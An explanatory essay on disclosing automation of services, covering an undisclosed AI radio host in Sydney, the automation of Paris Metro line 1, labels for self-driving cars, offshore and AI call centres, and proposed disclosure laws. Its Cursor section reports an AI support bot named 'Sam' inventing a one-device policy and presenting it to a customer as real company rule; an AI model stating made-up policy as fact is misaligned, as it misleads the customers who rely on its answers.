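# Should the public be told when a service has quietly become fully automated?

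## What it means for a service to become fully automated

A service is fully automated when no person handles or checks the individual case before the customer gets the result. When lifts lost their attendants and banks installed cash machines, nobody had to announce the change because anyone could see that no attendant or teller was there. But most customers of a telephone line, complaint desk or benefit office never saw the staff, so software can replace them without customers noticing, especially now that it can speak or write in a way that passes for human. Lawmakers in several places have had to decide whether operators must tell people about such a change, and their decisions differ.

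Workdays with Thy, a show on the Sydney radio station CADA, is an example of quiet automation. CADA plays music for a young audience and belongs to the Australian Radio Network (ARN). For about six months up to April 2025, the show ran from 11am to 3pm, Monday to Friday, with a presenter whose voice was generated by software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. Neither the station's website nor its publicity mentioned this, according to The Independent's *Australian radio station secretly used an AI host for six months*.

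Stephanie Coombes, a Sydney journalist, worked out after a tip-off that a radio presenter's voice was AI-generated. In The Carpet's *Meet Thy*, a post in her newsletter, she wrote that she could find no surname, biography or social media account for the presenter, and no announcement of the hiring. The only photograph of the presenter online was on two company pages. Coombes then took two clips from a broadcast archive, recorded on different days, in which the presenter introduced an "old school" track. When she laid one over the other, they sounded identical. The Australian Financial Review got the story confirmed, and ARN said it had been "trialling AI audio tools" with a staff member's voice. Lee (2025), in *'Tokenistic and backwards'*, reported that the company insisted the name, photograph and cloned voice all belonged to a real employee, who by Coombes's account worked in the finance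 department.

ARN had broken no broadcasting rule, since Australia had none on the subject. There is also no sign that listeners had minded. WorldDAB's *CADA tops DAB+ listening in Sydney* (2025) reports that the station gained 14,000 listeners in an audience survey that closed before the news broke, but that figure covers the whole station, and Thy's hours may not have contributed to the gain.

Outsiders never settled how much of the programme was automated. Lee (2025) reported in *ARN’s AI voice creator speaks out on 'presenter' Thy as bigger questions* that ElevenLabs called it a "fully-automated listening experience", and the trade site radioinfo wrote that AI generated the content of each voice break as well as the voice. But Coombes wrote in her follow-up, The Carpet's *Radio’s Most Cynical AI Experiment Just Got Exposed*, that a person typed out every sentence, ran it through the text-to-speech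 program and loaded the audio files into the station's playback system. If she is right, Thy was a synthetic voice reading a human script, and the programme was not fully automated.

### From a clerk with software to software alone

A shop that handles refund claims can automate the work to different grades. In the lowest grade, a clerk reads the claim, software finds the order and perhaps suggests a reply, and the clerk decides. In the next, software reads the claim, sets the amount and drafts the letter, and the clerk looks at the draft before it goes out. This is human review if the clerk has the time and authority to change the result. In the highest grade, full automation, the letter goes out without anyone having looked at it.

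These grades apply to individual cases, so one company can have cases in every grade. If the shop lets software settle every claim under £20 and sends the rest to a clerk, the same desk is fully automated for some customers and staffed for others. Auditing a sample of settled claims at the end of the month is good practice, but it does not move those claims down a grade, because the customers already have their answers. A route to a human, meaning a working way for the customer to have a person take over, gives the customer a second decision but does not change the grade of the first.

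Customers may well notice the early steps, such as faster replies or smoother phrasing. They have much less to notice in the last step, when the service removes the reviewing clerk, because the clerk never spoke to them. Letters still arrive from the same address in the same wording. The clerk's work showed only in the drafts the clerk changed, and a customer who sees one letter cannot know what an unreviewed one would have looked like.

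Even a voice, the most exposed part of a service, reveals little about whether the service is automated. In *Study*, a report for the trade magazine Radio Ink, Coats (2026) described a blind test in which 1,326 weekly radio listeners scored AI and human voiceovers nearly the same. Their reactions differed only after they learned which was which.

Often a service doesn't become fully automated on any particular day. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) surveyed 321 heads of customer service around the world in September and October 2025, and 63% were shrinking their frontline staff gradually, by not replacing people who left. When a department loses two people a quarter and software takes on their share of the cases, there are no layoffs for journalists to report, and even the department's managers might struggle to name the week in which the last letter reviewed by a person went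 out.

A service can be fully automated even when a person approves every decision, if that person has no realistic chance to change the outcome. Suppose the shop keeps one clerk on refunds and sends that clerk 400 drafts in an eight-hour shift. The clerk has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks, to read the claim, check the order and think about whether the amount is fair, and approves all 400. The shop could still truthfully tell a customer that a person checked every case.

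It is impossible to tell from the approval rate alone which description is right. If the software is very good, a careful reviewer with ten minutes per file would also approve nearly everything. To tell the two reviewers apart, somebody would have to slip in drafts with known mistakes and count how many the reviewer stops, or compare the time spent on each file with the time it takes to read one. Only the operator can do either. European law has a test for when human review is real enough, but most customers could not apply it because the operator holds the facts it depends on.

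A real reviewer can also become a nominal one without anyone deciding on it. In Gartner's (2025) survey of service leaders, 55% reported stable staffing while handling more customers. Software may be answering the simple questions well, which frees staff for harder ones, but each person may equally be glancing at more cases. A company's headcount would look the same either way.

### How many businesses have gone this way

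Official statistics count businesses that use AI, a far larger group than those where people no longer handle individual cases, so they set only an upper limit on AI-run services. Canada's statistics come closest to measuring this in customer service. According to Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026), 19.2% of businesses had used AI in their products or services during the past year, up from 6.1% two years earlier. Of those users, 28.2% had virtual agents or chatbots, or about 5% of all Canadian businesses. Among AI users with 100 or more employees, the share was 50.5%. Large firms serve more customers each, so the proportion of customers who encounter a chatbot is presumably well above 5%.

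A smaller number in the same survey may matter more. Among the AI-using businesses, 13.7% used AI decision-making systems, up from 5.7% a year before. Because more businesses were also using AI, the share of all businesses with such a system rose almost fourfold, from about 0.7% to 2.6%. Some of those systems will make decisions about stock levels or machinery, not customers. The ones that decide customers' cases are harder to spot than a chatbot because they need not interact with anyone.

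Another Canadian survey, for the federal Privacy Commissioner, produced a lower figure. According to the Western Standard, 16% of businesses used AI and 15% of those used it for customer service such as chatbots, or roughly 2.4% of all businesses. The figures probably differ because the surveys asked different questions. A chatbot that helps a firm's own staff would count only in the Statistics Canada figure.

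In the United States, 19.8% of businesses used AI in early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). In the European Union, 20.0% of enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to data.europa.eu. These figures cover every use of AI, from marketing copy to fraud checks.

Firms mostly use AI at the lower grades of automation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed a special set of AI questions that the Census Bureau put to American firms between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms that used AI, 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of AI. About 117,000 businesses answered, but the response rate was about 10%, so these figures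 depend on the Bureau's weighting to correct for who answered.

Customer service departments are further along in automation than the average firm. One in five service leaders surveyed by Gartner had already cut agent staffing because of AI, and 31% had made or were planning layoffs by early 2027. Gartner sells advice to these departments, and its respondents are not a random sample of employers, so the figures work better as a picture of large service operations than as a national estimate. Even there, 85% were giving new duties to their remaining human agents. Departments commonly automate some cases fully and give human agents more demanding work on others, which is hard for a customer to see from outside.

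### What an operator could tell people

An operator could give any of three kinds of notice. An identity notice tells a person during a conversation that they are talking to a machine, for example in a sentence at the start of a phone call or a label above a chat window. A decision notice tells a person that a decision about them was automated. A change notice tells the public that a service once run by people no longer is.

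A company can tell customers that they are talking to a machine, that a machine made a decision about them, or that people no longer staff the service. It can disclose any one of these without the others. A bank may label its chat window as automated while a loan officer makes every decision. A refusal letter may carry a named clerk's signature even though no person looked at the decision. A customer who is told that both the chat and the decision were automated still doesn't know whether the bank has closed its lending department.

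Australia's response to the CADA affair is closest to an identity notice. In February 2026, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), which regulates broadcasting, registered a new industry code. It requires commercial radio stations to tell listeners when a synthetic voice hosts a regularly scheduled programme or news broadcast (ACMA, *AI disclosure required under new commercial radio rules*, 2026). The code took effect on 1 July, and ACMA's *New commercial radio code now in effect* (2026) describes it as the country's first broadcasting code with provisions on AI transparency.

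The duty depends on the voice, so the dispute over who wrote Thy's lines does not affect it. It would therefore not apply to a human presenter reading a script written entirely by software.

A station may also put the notice on its website or social media instead of on air, and the code exempts streaming services, advertisements, and weather and traffic reports, according to Dudley-Nicholson in *Artificial announcers to be outed in radio rule refresh*. Someone who never looks at the station's website or social media could hear a synthetic host every weekday without finding out. Simon Kennedy, president of the Australian Association of Voice Actors, called the rules "not close to good enough" and wanted a legal right to know whenever the voice is not human.

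The customer is the obvious person to tell, but third parties, regulators and the public also have a stake. Third parties are people who did not choose the service but are affected by its result, such as job applicants rejected by an employer's software. In the CADA case, one was Teresa Lim, the voice actors' vice president, who had recorded advertisements for ARN. She told Lee that nobody had ever discussed with her whether her recordings had gone into ElevenLabs' software. A regulator can use facts that would mean little to a customer, such as how many seconds a reviewer spends on a file. The public includes future customers, the workers who used to do the job and, for a government office, the taxpayers who fund it.

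What people can do with the information depends on when they get it. A customer who learns beforehand can go elsewhere or ask for a person. One who learns along with the result can contest it, and one who learns a year later may find that the deadline for an appeal has passed. A public notice of the change leaves room to object only if it comes before the switch. ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, defended the radio rules by saying they let audiences make more informed decisions about their listening, which requires notice before or during the programme.

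People who think customers are owed notice argue that the operator knows who or what handles a case and the customer does not. The customer may want to act on that information by leaving, asking for a person or knowing whom to blame. On this view, notice is owed whether or not the machine does worse work. Lim's complaint about CADA was that listeners "have been deceived into thinking it's a real person", and it would apply however well Thy presented.

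The opposing view, the equal-outcomes claim, is that notice is unnecessary when the automated service does as well as the human one. If customers get their refund, train or afternoon of music as quickly, accurately and cheaply as before, nothing has happened to them that needs announcing. Companies change suppliers, move call centres and reassign clerks without telling customers, few of whom expect to be told. Those who hold this view may add that a notice can do harm by leading people to rate a service lower even though its quality has not changed.

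## Driverless trains and self-driving cars

A metro train with no driver's cab is one of the most obviously automated services, while a self-driving car can look exactly like any other car. Few people argue about whether a railway should announce that its trains have no drivers. The public and the people who build self-driving cars, however, tend to disagree about whether the cars should carry a sign or a light.

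### The grades of train automation

Railways sort trains into five grades of automation (GoA) by which jobs staff still do. The definitions below follow Klemenz and Norrenbrock (2014), in *Automated Metros*. The last column is an inference from them.

| Grade | What the system does | What staff do | Whom a passenger can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA0 | Nothing | The driver keeps the route, distance and speed safe | A driver |
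| GoA1 | Keeps the route clear and trains apart | The driver does everything else | A driver |
| GoA2 | Also accelerates and brakes | The driver watches the track and the doors and handles emergencies | A driver |
| GoA3 | Drives the train | An attendant on board looks after boarding and emergencies | Perhaps an attendant |
| GoA4 | Drives the train and supervises boarding | Control-centre staff help in emergencies | Nobody |

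GoA4, or unattended train operation, is the railway's version of a fully automated service, though people in a control centre still watch the whole line.

On a train, unlike at the refund desk, customers notice the last step of automation, because the driver is gone. Before that, passengers can't tell whether the driver is working the brakes or watching a computer do it, so a railway can move from GoA0 to GoA2 without passengers knowing. *Automation of Paris’ oldest metro line* (Fourtune, Churchill and colleagues, 2012) reports that Line 1 of the Paris Metro had automatic train control from 1972. Passengers could see that something had changed only when the drivers were removed, some forty years later.

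### How Paris converted line 1

RATP, which runs the Paris Metro, opened a new driverless line in 1998. It later automated Line 1, which dates from 1900 and carried about 725,000 passengers a day. Gérald Churchill, who ran the project for RATP, wrote that no network had ever automated a working line without interrupting traffic. In *The automation of Paris subway line 1 contributes to on-going modernisation* (2012), he gave two main reasons for automating the line. Its signalling and control equipment needed replacing anyway, and people on the tracks or blocking the doors caused 72% of its delays. RATP put the cost at €600 million, 4% more than the price of replacing the old equipment, according to Intelligent Transport's *RATP sees first automated trains in service on Line 1* (2011).

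RATP's board approved the project in April 2004 and heavy work began in September 2007. Crews worked about three hours a night at around a hundred sites, and completed some 13,500 jobs before the first automatic trains ran. RATP still had to close each station for a weekend while concrete dried, and it shut sections of the line late in the evening or on Sunday mornings for tests. According to Churchill, 0.7% of passengers had to change their journey.

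Before the trains changed, the line needed barriers on its platforms, because there would be no driver to see a person on the track. RATP chose half-height platform doors after testing three kinds on another line in 2006. Bérault was the first working station to get them, in March 2009, and Bastille was the last, in April 2011.

The platform doors brought a new danger, because on curved platforms a passenger could be caught between them and the train doors when both were closed. On an ordinary line the driver watches for this. On line 1 engineers fitted emergency release bars on the track side and, at Bastille's widest gaps, laser sensors that detect a person. Fourtune and colleagues counted more than 165 risks that the project had to deal with, and RATP had to analyse all of the drivers' safety tasks before it could replace them. Most passengers had probably never thought about those tasks,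 so knowing that the driver has gone tells them very little about which tasks had to be replaced.

ClearSy's *Full automation of line 1 of the Paris Métro, a service project* includes a 2010 plan for the first automatic train to carry passengers in June 2011. But trials began on 8 July, and passengers first boarded on 3 November. Eight automatic trains first ran alongside the driven ones, and about two more were due to join them each month. RATP divided the ends of the line into red zones, where nobody could walk, and green zones, where walking was allowed, to protect drivers who had to cross the tracks to reach their trains.

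The early months of automation on line 1 were difficult. RATP's slides in *Automatisation de la ligne 1* (2012), a presentation published by the regional transport authority, Île-de-France Mobilités, show that the 1998 line ran without passengers for six months before it opened, while line 1 had the equivalent of one day. Some trains lost contact with the control system or could not determine their own position, and some had trouble with their doors. Delays on the driven trains were short but frequent, while those on the automatic trains were rare but usually long. An average delay figure would hide that difference, which matters to any claim that the two services performed equally.

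By March 2012, 22 of the 50 trains were automatic. RATP planned to run only automatic trains at night from that month, at weekends from July and at all times from December 2012. *Metro line 1*, RATP's history of the line, dates the end of the changeover to 16 February 2013. By then, driven and driverless trains had shared the line for a little over fifteen months.

### What staff and passengers knew

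RATP told its staff about the plans long before passengers could see any change. It began a campaign among employees and unions in 2002, before it had commissioned a feasibility study, and informed over 3,600 operating staff about the modernisation programme. It reached a first agreement with the unions in July 2004. Two more, in December 2007, covered how the line would run and the driving jobs.

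Drivers could train for other work, move to other lines or take a job with the automatic system. According to RATP's slides for a committee on the line, in Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012), 95% of the line's drivers in February 2012 had only recently qualified, and RATP planned to move them elsewhere on the network as the automatic trains arrived. Presumably many of the longer-serving drivers had already left the line. RATP had also brought in 16 line assistants and 42 operations supervisors, both new roles.

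This is management's version, and drivers might tell it differently. The slides mention "organisational, even social" tensions when faults in the new system left operators with extra work. Still, RATP gave the people whose jobs were going years of warning and a say in what came next, while Teresa Lim, the voice actor who had recorded advertisements for CADA's owner, was given no warning and no say.

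Passengers heard about the conversion through newspapers, posters, station announcements and the internet. That campaign was probably mainly about the disruption, since Churchill describes it as a way of getting people through the closures. But RATP also launched the automatic trains at a public ceremony attended by a government minister and the president of the region. Together, the campaign and the ceremony served as a change notice, which the public received by the time the first automatic trains began running.

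Passengers hardly needed to be told that the line was being automated. Platform doors had been appearing along it for more than two years, and the new trains had no driver's cab, so passengers at the front stood where the driver would have sat. While both kinds of train were running, anyone who disliked the automatic ones could in principle wait for a driven one. Driven trains became rarer as new trains arrived, and the choice ended when the last one was withdrawn. Seeing that a service has no staff helps people avoid it only while a staffed one is still running.

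Line 1 passengers can also still reach a person. Each automatic train has call buttons that connect them to the control centre. ITS International, a transport trade magazine, described three supervisors there with access to 600 cameras, and a fourth employee who answered passengers. RATP also put more staff in the stations.

RATP counted 351 complaints about line 1 in 2009, 356 in 2010 and 346 in 2011, on a line that carries roughly 170 million passengers a year. These flat figures are weak evidence of whether passengers minded driverless trains, which ran only in the last two months of that period and made up a small part of the service. The effect of the notice is also unknown, because RATP could not have converted the line in secret and there is no quiet conversion to compare it with.

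### What people say they want on a train

At a British rail summer school in July 2014, 50 people filled in a questionnaire about unattended trains. All of them were studying or teaching about railways, and three-quarters were under 30. Most said that using an unattended train would not worry them, and 78% rated the technology good or very good. Yet 93% of the women (13 of 14) and 72% of the men wanted a driverless train to have a "fake" driver's room. Half of the men and 43% of the women worried about technical failure.

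A fake driver's cab makes an unstaffed train look staffed, which is the opposite of what a notice would do. But the people who asked for the cab knew it would be empty. They may have wanted something familiar, or a place from which a person could take over if the system failed.

An online panel in Sydney gave a similar answer in June 2016, three years before the city's first driverless line was due to open. Of the 219 people whose answers were analysed, more than 60% wanted to keep the driver's cab. Half of those who used Sydney's trains at least monthly said they would worry about safety, as did 67% of the rest. Having a driver on board was "very important" to 43% of the regular users and 71% of the others. Residents had received little information about how the new line would work, so some of the worry may have come from not knowing what to expect. The gap between the two groups is wide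 but uncertain, because only 96 people in the sample were regular users.

In the newest and broadest survey, *Acceptability of Autonomous Trains in Europe*, Borsci, Kusumastuti and colleagues asked 519 people in 23 European countries between May and September 2025 which grade of automation they preferred. The most popular, at 47%, was GoA3, where the train drives itself and an attendant rides along. GoA2, with a driver in the cab, had 36%, and only 7% chose a train with nobody on board. The survey was about railways in general, where journeys are longer than on a metro and the next station may be far away.

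The survey covered 23 countries, with an average of about 23 respondents in each. About 70% of the valid answers came from a paid online panel and the rest from volunteers who found the survey on social media. Respondents were 37 years old on average, and 61% were men. In at least one earlier survey, older people accepted automation least, and they are probably underrepresented here. If so, the true share of people who want an unattended train could be even lower than 7%.

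People seem to miss having somebody to turn to. Borsci and colleagues review a French study with 30 interviews in which people linked the absence of staff with feeling abandoned, especially in a medical emergency or when another passenger threatened them. They also distrusted remote supervisors, who might be busy with several trains at once. In the 2025 survey, people who would accept a remote link in place of staff on board were more likely to support the trains. People in Germany seem more comfortable with unattended trains. In *A survey on the acceptance of unattended trains* (2023), Morast, Voß and colleagues found that respondents generally accepted them but worried about cyberattacks.

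Experience with automation may also increase support. In another survey that Borsci and colleagues cite, respondents who had already used some autonomous vehicle were three times as likely to strongly support driverless trains. This may be partly because enthusiasts are the first to try such vehicles. But if riding reassures people, the answers of those who have never seen a driverless train poorly predict how passengers will feel after a year of commuting on one.

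### Cars that look like any other

All these surveys measure whether people want a driver. None of the results reported here shows whether people want to be told when there isn't one. On a metro that question hardly arises, because everyone can see that the train has no cab. European law similarly drops its duty of notice where it is obvious that a machine is involved.

A pedestrian who wants to cross the road has a second or two to look through a windscreen, perhaps in the dark. If they look closely enough, they can tell that a robotaxi is driving itself because the driver's seat is empty, just as train passengers can tell that the system is driving when they see nobody at the front. In other cars, someone sits in the driver's seat while the system drives. Mercedes's Drive Pilot, for example, drives the car under certain conditions, and the person behind the wheel has to take over when prompted.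 A pedestrian who sees that person wrongly concludes that they are driving.

The people affected also differ. Metro passengers chose to board the train, but a cyclist overtaken by a self-driving car made no choice about the car and will usually be gone before anyone could explain anything.

*Driverless Futures?* (Tennant, Stares and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 4,860 people in Britain at the end of 2021, and 86% agreed that people sharing the road must be able to tell when a car is driving itself. In a parallel American survey of 1,890 people, 78% agreed. The British sample came from commercial online panels, with quotas for age and gender, and the researchers advise caution in generalising from it. But a majority that large would remain a majority even with considerable sampling error.

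Experts were far less likely to agree with the statement. Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022) published a companion report, under the same title, on 80 people with a professional or keen personal interest in the technology, and only 46% agreed. "Expert" is a loose word here, since fewer than half were involved in developing the technology. The researchers approached 48 participants directly and found the other 32 through Reddit forums, and almost 90% of the sample were men.

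The published figures also clash. The British report gives the 46% but then adds that 61% of the experts reject the statement, and both cannot be true of the same 80 people. The expert report repeats the 46%. It also fits the account by HERE, a mapping company, which wrote in a blog post that nearly half of the experts agreed and almost a third did not think such vehicles should be identified. The 61% is therefore probably a mistake. (HERE in turn gives the public figure as 87%, one point above the report.)

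Respondents wanted self-driving cars to fit in with ordinary traffic, and 86% said the vehicles must follow the same rules as everyone else. But they also wanted to be able to tell which cars were self-driving.

### For and against a label

One argument for labels is consent. Companies test self-driving cars on public roads, among people who never volunteered, and HERE lists informed consent as something that labelling makes possible. But a pedestrian who spots a labelled car can do little except wait for it to pass, so it would be more accurate to call the label a warning, which is still useful.

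A better argument for telling people is that they can take more care. A self-driving car may behave differently from a human driver, for instance by braking earlier or stopping for something a person would drive past. Drivers behind it can leave more room if they know it is driving itself. Pedestrians who try to make eye contact at a crossing would also know that nobody is driving, even if someone is sitting in the car. In the British survey, 51% of those who answered the questions on zebra crossings thought pedestrians would want to communicate with a self-driving car as they do with a human driver.

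Labels also let people form a view of self-driving vehicles from their own encounters with them, which they can't do if they don't know which vehicles drive themselves. Labels also help complaints reach the right company, because a cyclist who has a near miss with an unmarked self-driving car will report a bad driver, if they report anyone, and the company that wrote the software may never hear of it.

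Opponents of labels fear that other road users will bully self-driving cars. A car programmed to be careful will give way, so a driver who recognises one can cut in front of it with little risk. Clear majorities of the experts expected this, as did many members of the public. But if the cars are that cautious, regular road users will learn to recognise them by the way they drive, and many test vehicles already carry conspicuous sensors on the roof. A label would then add little to the bullying. Their argument is strongest for cars that look and drive almost like any other, which are also the cars that people can't identify without a label.

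The other objection, which HERE notes, is that a label could imply that other drivers, not the manufacturer, are responsible for the driverless car. After a collision, a company could say that the pedestrian saw the sign and should have kept clear. The worry is reasonable, and most respondents, both public and expert, rejected the idea that pedestrians should have to adapt to the cars. However, lawmakers could address this worry with a rule that a label does not change anyone's duty of care. It is harder to see how any rule could inform people if the cars are unmarked.

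Researchers can test how much labels change behaviour. In *Not all explicit cues help communicate* (2024), pedestrians judged videos of an approaching car that either yielded or did not. The car appeared in five forms: an ordinary car with a visible driver, a driverless one with no markings, and versions that added a text label, then a roof sensor, then an electronic display on the grille. The general conclusion is that not all explicit cues help communication. The design is useful because it separates knowing what the car is from knowing what it is about to do. A label identifying the car as automated does not tell pedestrians at the kerb whether it will stop, which is mainly what they need to know.

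### Turquoise lights

The most developed label is a turquoise light. The engineering body SAE has a recommended practice, J3134, for using turquoise marker lamps to show that an automated driving system is switched on. The practice is not binding.

According to Electrek's *If you see a Mercedes EQS with turquoise lights, it’s driving itself* (2023), Mercedes-Benz was the first carmaker to get permission, in California and Nevada, to use turquoise lights that show a car is driving itself. They are in the front and rear lights and the two outside mirrors. Nevada lets Mercedes-Benz fit them to production cars from model year 2026, until the legislature changes the law. According to AutoVision News, California allowed them for two years, only on test cars on freeways. That permit has expired unless the state has extended it.

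The lamps needed a special permit in California because they would otherwise have conflicted with the state's vehicle code. California Highway Patrol's *Mercedes-Benz Blue-Green Marker Lamps* (2024), a bulletin of 5 January, exempts the cars from two sections of the code so that the company can study how other road users interact with the lamps. The permits in both states allow the lamps but do not require anyone to fit them.

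When Mercedes got its permits, neither the United States as a whole, nor China, nor the United Nations body that writes vehicle rules for much of the world had a general framework for turquoise lights on production cars, according to Telematics Wire's *Mercedes receives approval for turquoise autonomous lights*. At least one developer in China has put similar lamps on its robotaxis ahead of such rules.

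GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a 1 June draft from a group of vehicle-lighting experts that is now before the UN, would require cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles with automated driving systems to have turquoise lamps at the front and rear and, depending on their length, at the sides. The lamps would come on by themselves in fully automated mode, and nobody could switch them by hand. Countries would still have to adopt the requirement.

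If the lamps are permitted but not required, a pedestrian who sees a lit lamp knows that the system is driving, but an unlit car could be driven by either a person or the system. People who get used to the lamps might even assume more confidently than before that an unmarked self-driving car has a human driver. A missing light is informative only if every self-driving car must have the lamp.

Pedestrians can't rely on turquoise lights to identify self-driving cars if any driver can buy the lights as decoration. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a post with pictures of vehicles that had turquoise lights but no working automated driving system. For the signal to work, rules must require the lights on self-driving cars and prohibit them on all others.

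### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

British law regulates self-driving cars by how well they drive. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles for deciding whether a vehicle can travel "autonomously and safely". Under those principles, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain must be safer with them than without them.

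The government has still had to work out what "careful and competent" driving means. For the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), researchers held separate workshops with drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. Participants accepted the principle once they understood that it set a standard above the average driver, but found the wording ambiguous. They described a careful and competent driver by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions, and hardly mentioned casualty statistics. They wanted the government to set the standard and independent bodies to check it, and they distrusted information straight from manufacturers.

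The Act's benchmark is about results. A regulator can apply it with test scenarios, simulations and collision data, and a car can pass whether or not people on the pavement know it is driving itself. Like the equal-outcomes claim, it compares the machine's results with those of a competent person. But meeting the benchmark doesn't settle whether a car needs a label, and Parliament could require cars both to pass and to be labelled.

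The British survey suggests that the wish for labels would not fade entirely once self-driving cars are safe enough, though someone who holds the equal-outcomes claim might expect it to. Tennant and colleagues found that 61% of respondents wanted the cars to be much safer than the safest human driver, or never to cause a serious collision, which is a stricter standard than the Act's. Since 86% of the same respondents wanted the cars to be identifiable, at least 47% wanted both.

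## Call centres, from offshore workers to AI agents

Someone who phones a helpline has even less to go on than a pedestrian watching a car, because they only hear a voice. Companies made use of this long before software could hold a conversation. From the late 1990s, many American and British firms moved their call centres to India, the Philippines and other places with lower wages. Workers in some of these centres used English first names on shift and were trained to sound American or British. Callers dialled the same number as before, heard the same company name and got much the same script.

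### The dispute over offshore agents

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone and cable companies, collected complaints about offshore call centres in *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026). Callers wrote that agents did not understand them or only read from a script. The FCC also cited its 2015 settlement with AT&T, whose call-centre staff in three foreign countries had sold the customer information needed to unlock stolen phones. The evidence that offshore agents give worse service on average is weaker, consisting largely of individual complaints and articles, some from companies with services to sell.

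The Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that represents many call-centre staff, backed the United States Call Center Worker and Consumer Protection Act. The bill, which NABET-CWA's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Protect Call Center Workers* describes, would have required agents to disclose their location and allowed callers to ask for a transfer to a centre in the United States. Members of both parties sponsored later versions, but Congress never passed one.

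The FCC revived both ideas in March 2026, but only for phone, cable and similar companies. According to the law firm HWG (2026), providers would have to disclose at the start of each call handled abroad that it was offshore, and perhaps name the country. The FCC also suggested capping the share of calls sent abroad at 30%. It was still taking comments in May, according to Cahill's *FCC Seeks To Regulate Use Of Offshore Call Centers* (2026).

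Offshoring is a close precedent for quiet automation because in both cases the company replaces its agents but keeps the script. The remedies are also similar. Telling callers where an agent is located is like telling them whether the agent is an AI, and letting them transfer to an American agent is like letting them transfer to a human. In both disputes, companies can argue that customers get equal outcomes.

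But a call-centre worker in Manila is still a person who handles the case and can call over a supervisor, so an offshore helpline is not fully automated, however little authority the worker has. Mistakes can also spread further in an automated service, because a program that gets a policy wrong can mislead everyone who asks, not just the callers on one worker's shift.

An offshore worker who must open every call by naming the country they work in has to deal with whatever the caller thinks of that country. No worker is in that position when callers are told they are talking to software, so in this respect disclosure is easier to justify for AI agents than for offshore workers.

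Offshoring is easier to report than automation, though, because a company knows in advance when it will close one centre and move the work to another, whereas automation often has no set date.

### Klarna and the work of 700 agents

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, was unusually open about automating its customer service. In February 2024 it announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, that repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, and that customers now resolved their enquiries in under two minutes instead of 11. Customers could still ask for a person.

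The announcement served as notice of the change, but its natural audience was investors and the press, and a customer asking about a late parcel may never have seen it. The figure of 700 described the amount of work, not the number of employees dismissed, because Klarna bought much of its customer service from outside firms.

Those figures made Klarna a strong example for the equal-outcomes claim, but in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had fallen as a result. Klarna began recruiting people again, in a small pilot that allowed remote work, so that customers could always reach a human.

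Headlines that called this a retreat from AI overstated the change. Later in 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, more than at launch, but the company had changed its view of the cases the assistant handled badly. Klarna's published figures did not show those cases separately, and an average satisfaction score can hide them, much as an average delay would have done on line 1. Outsiders also could not check the figures.

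### Commonwealth Bank and the 45 jobs

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot on its phone lines. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union, which was able to check this claim, disputed it and took the bank to Australia's workplace tribunal. The union said that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones to cope.

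In August the bank reversed the cuts. It conceded that it had not properly considered all the relevant business factors when it decided it did not need the 45 roles. It apologised to the employees, who could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

Callers could not have won that argument, because someone who waits twenty minutes can't tell whether the queue was shorter before the bot arrived. The staff knew because they worked the queue, and they could object because the bank had to tell them about the cuts. If the bank had let the 45 jobs lapse as people left, the union might have had no decision to challenge. This is a reason to notify workers as well as customers, at least when a company justifies a change by its results.

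### Cursor's "Sam"

Customers of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI made by the American company Anysphere, found the mistake themselves but misjudged its cause. In April 2025, some users found that Cursor logged them out whenever they switched computers. One wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", who said that a subscription covered only one device, as a security measure.

"Sam" was an AI program and had made up the policy. But the reply read like a company employee stating a rule, so users on Reddit took it as real policy. Many programmers work on both a desktop and a laptop, and some announced they were cancelling.

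Cursor then posted that customers were free to use several machines and that the answer had come from an AI support bot. Michael Truell, a co-founder, apologised on the programmers' forum Hacker News. He said a change meant to make logins more secure had probably caused the trouble, the customer had received a refund, and Cursor would now label AI replies in email support. The company still used AI for the first reply.

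A label saying the reply came from a bot would have given the customer a reason to doubt it and ask for a person before telling everyone else, though the answer would still have been wrong. The invented rule would also have looked like a fault to report, rather than an employee's unpopular rule and a reason to leave. The company lost customers because it had not disclosed that the reply was automated.

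An AI agent called "Sam" can hide who or what is answering, as borrowed names did in offshore call centres, where "Sam" might have been a worker in Bangalore. Companies have a commercial motive to use such names. In one experiment with sales calls, customers bought far less once they knew they were talking to a machine.

### The Keep Call Centers in America Act

The U.S. Senate's *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (2025) addresses both the old dispute over offshoring and the new one over AI. Its sponsors are Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, and Jim Justice, a Republican from West Virginia. CWA, the union behind the earlier offshoring bills, also supports this one, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

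A business would have to make its agents state their location at the beginning of each customer service call or message, unless everyone on the company's side was in the United States. If it used AI, it would have to disclose that at the beginning too. In either case it would have to tell customers about their right to be transferred to a person in the United States, and "immediately transfer" anyone who asked. Callers should be able to ask by voice where possible, for example by saying "agent".

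Every year the business would certify to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, whether it had complied. The FTC could treat violations as unfair or deceptive practices. Certification would give the agency a yearly statement to check, but the business would still be assessing its own compliance, and the bill does not list the records it would need to keep.

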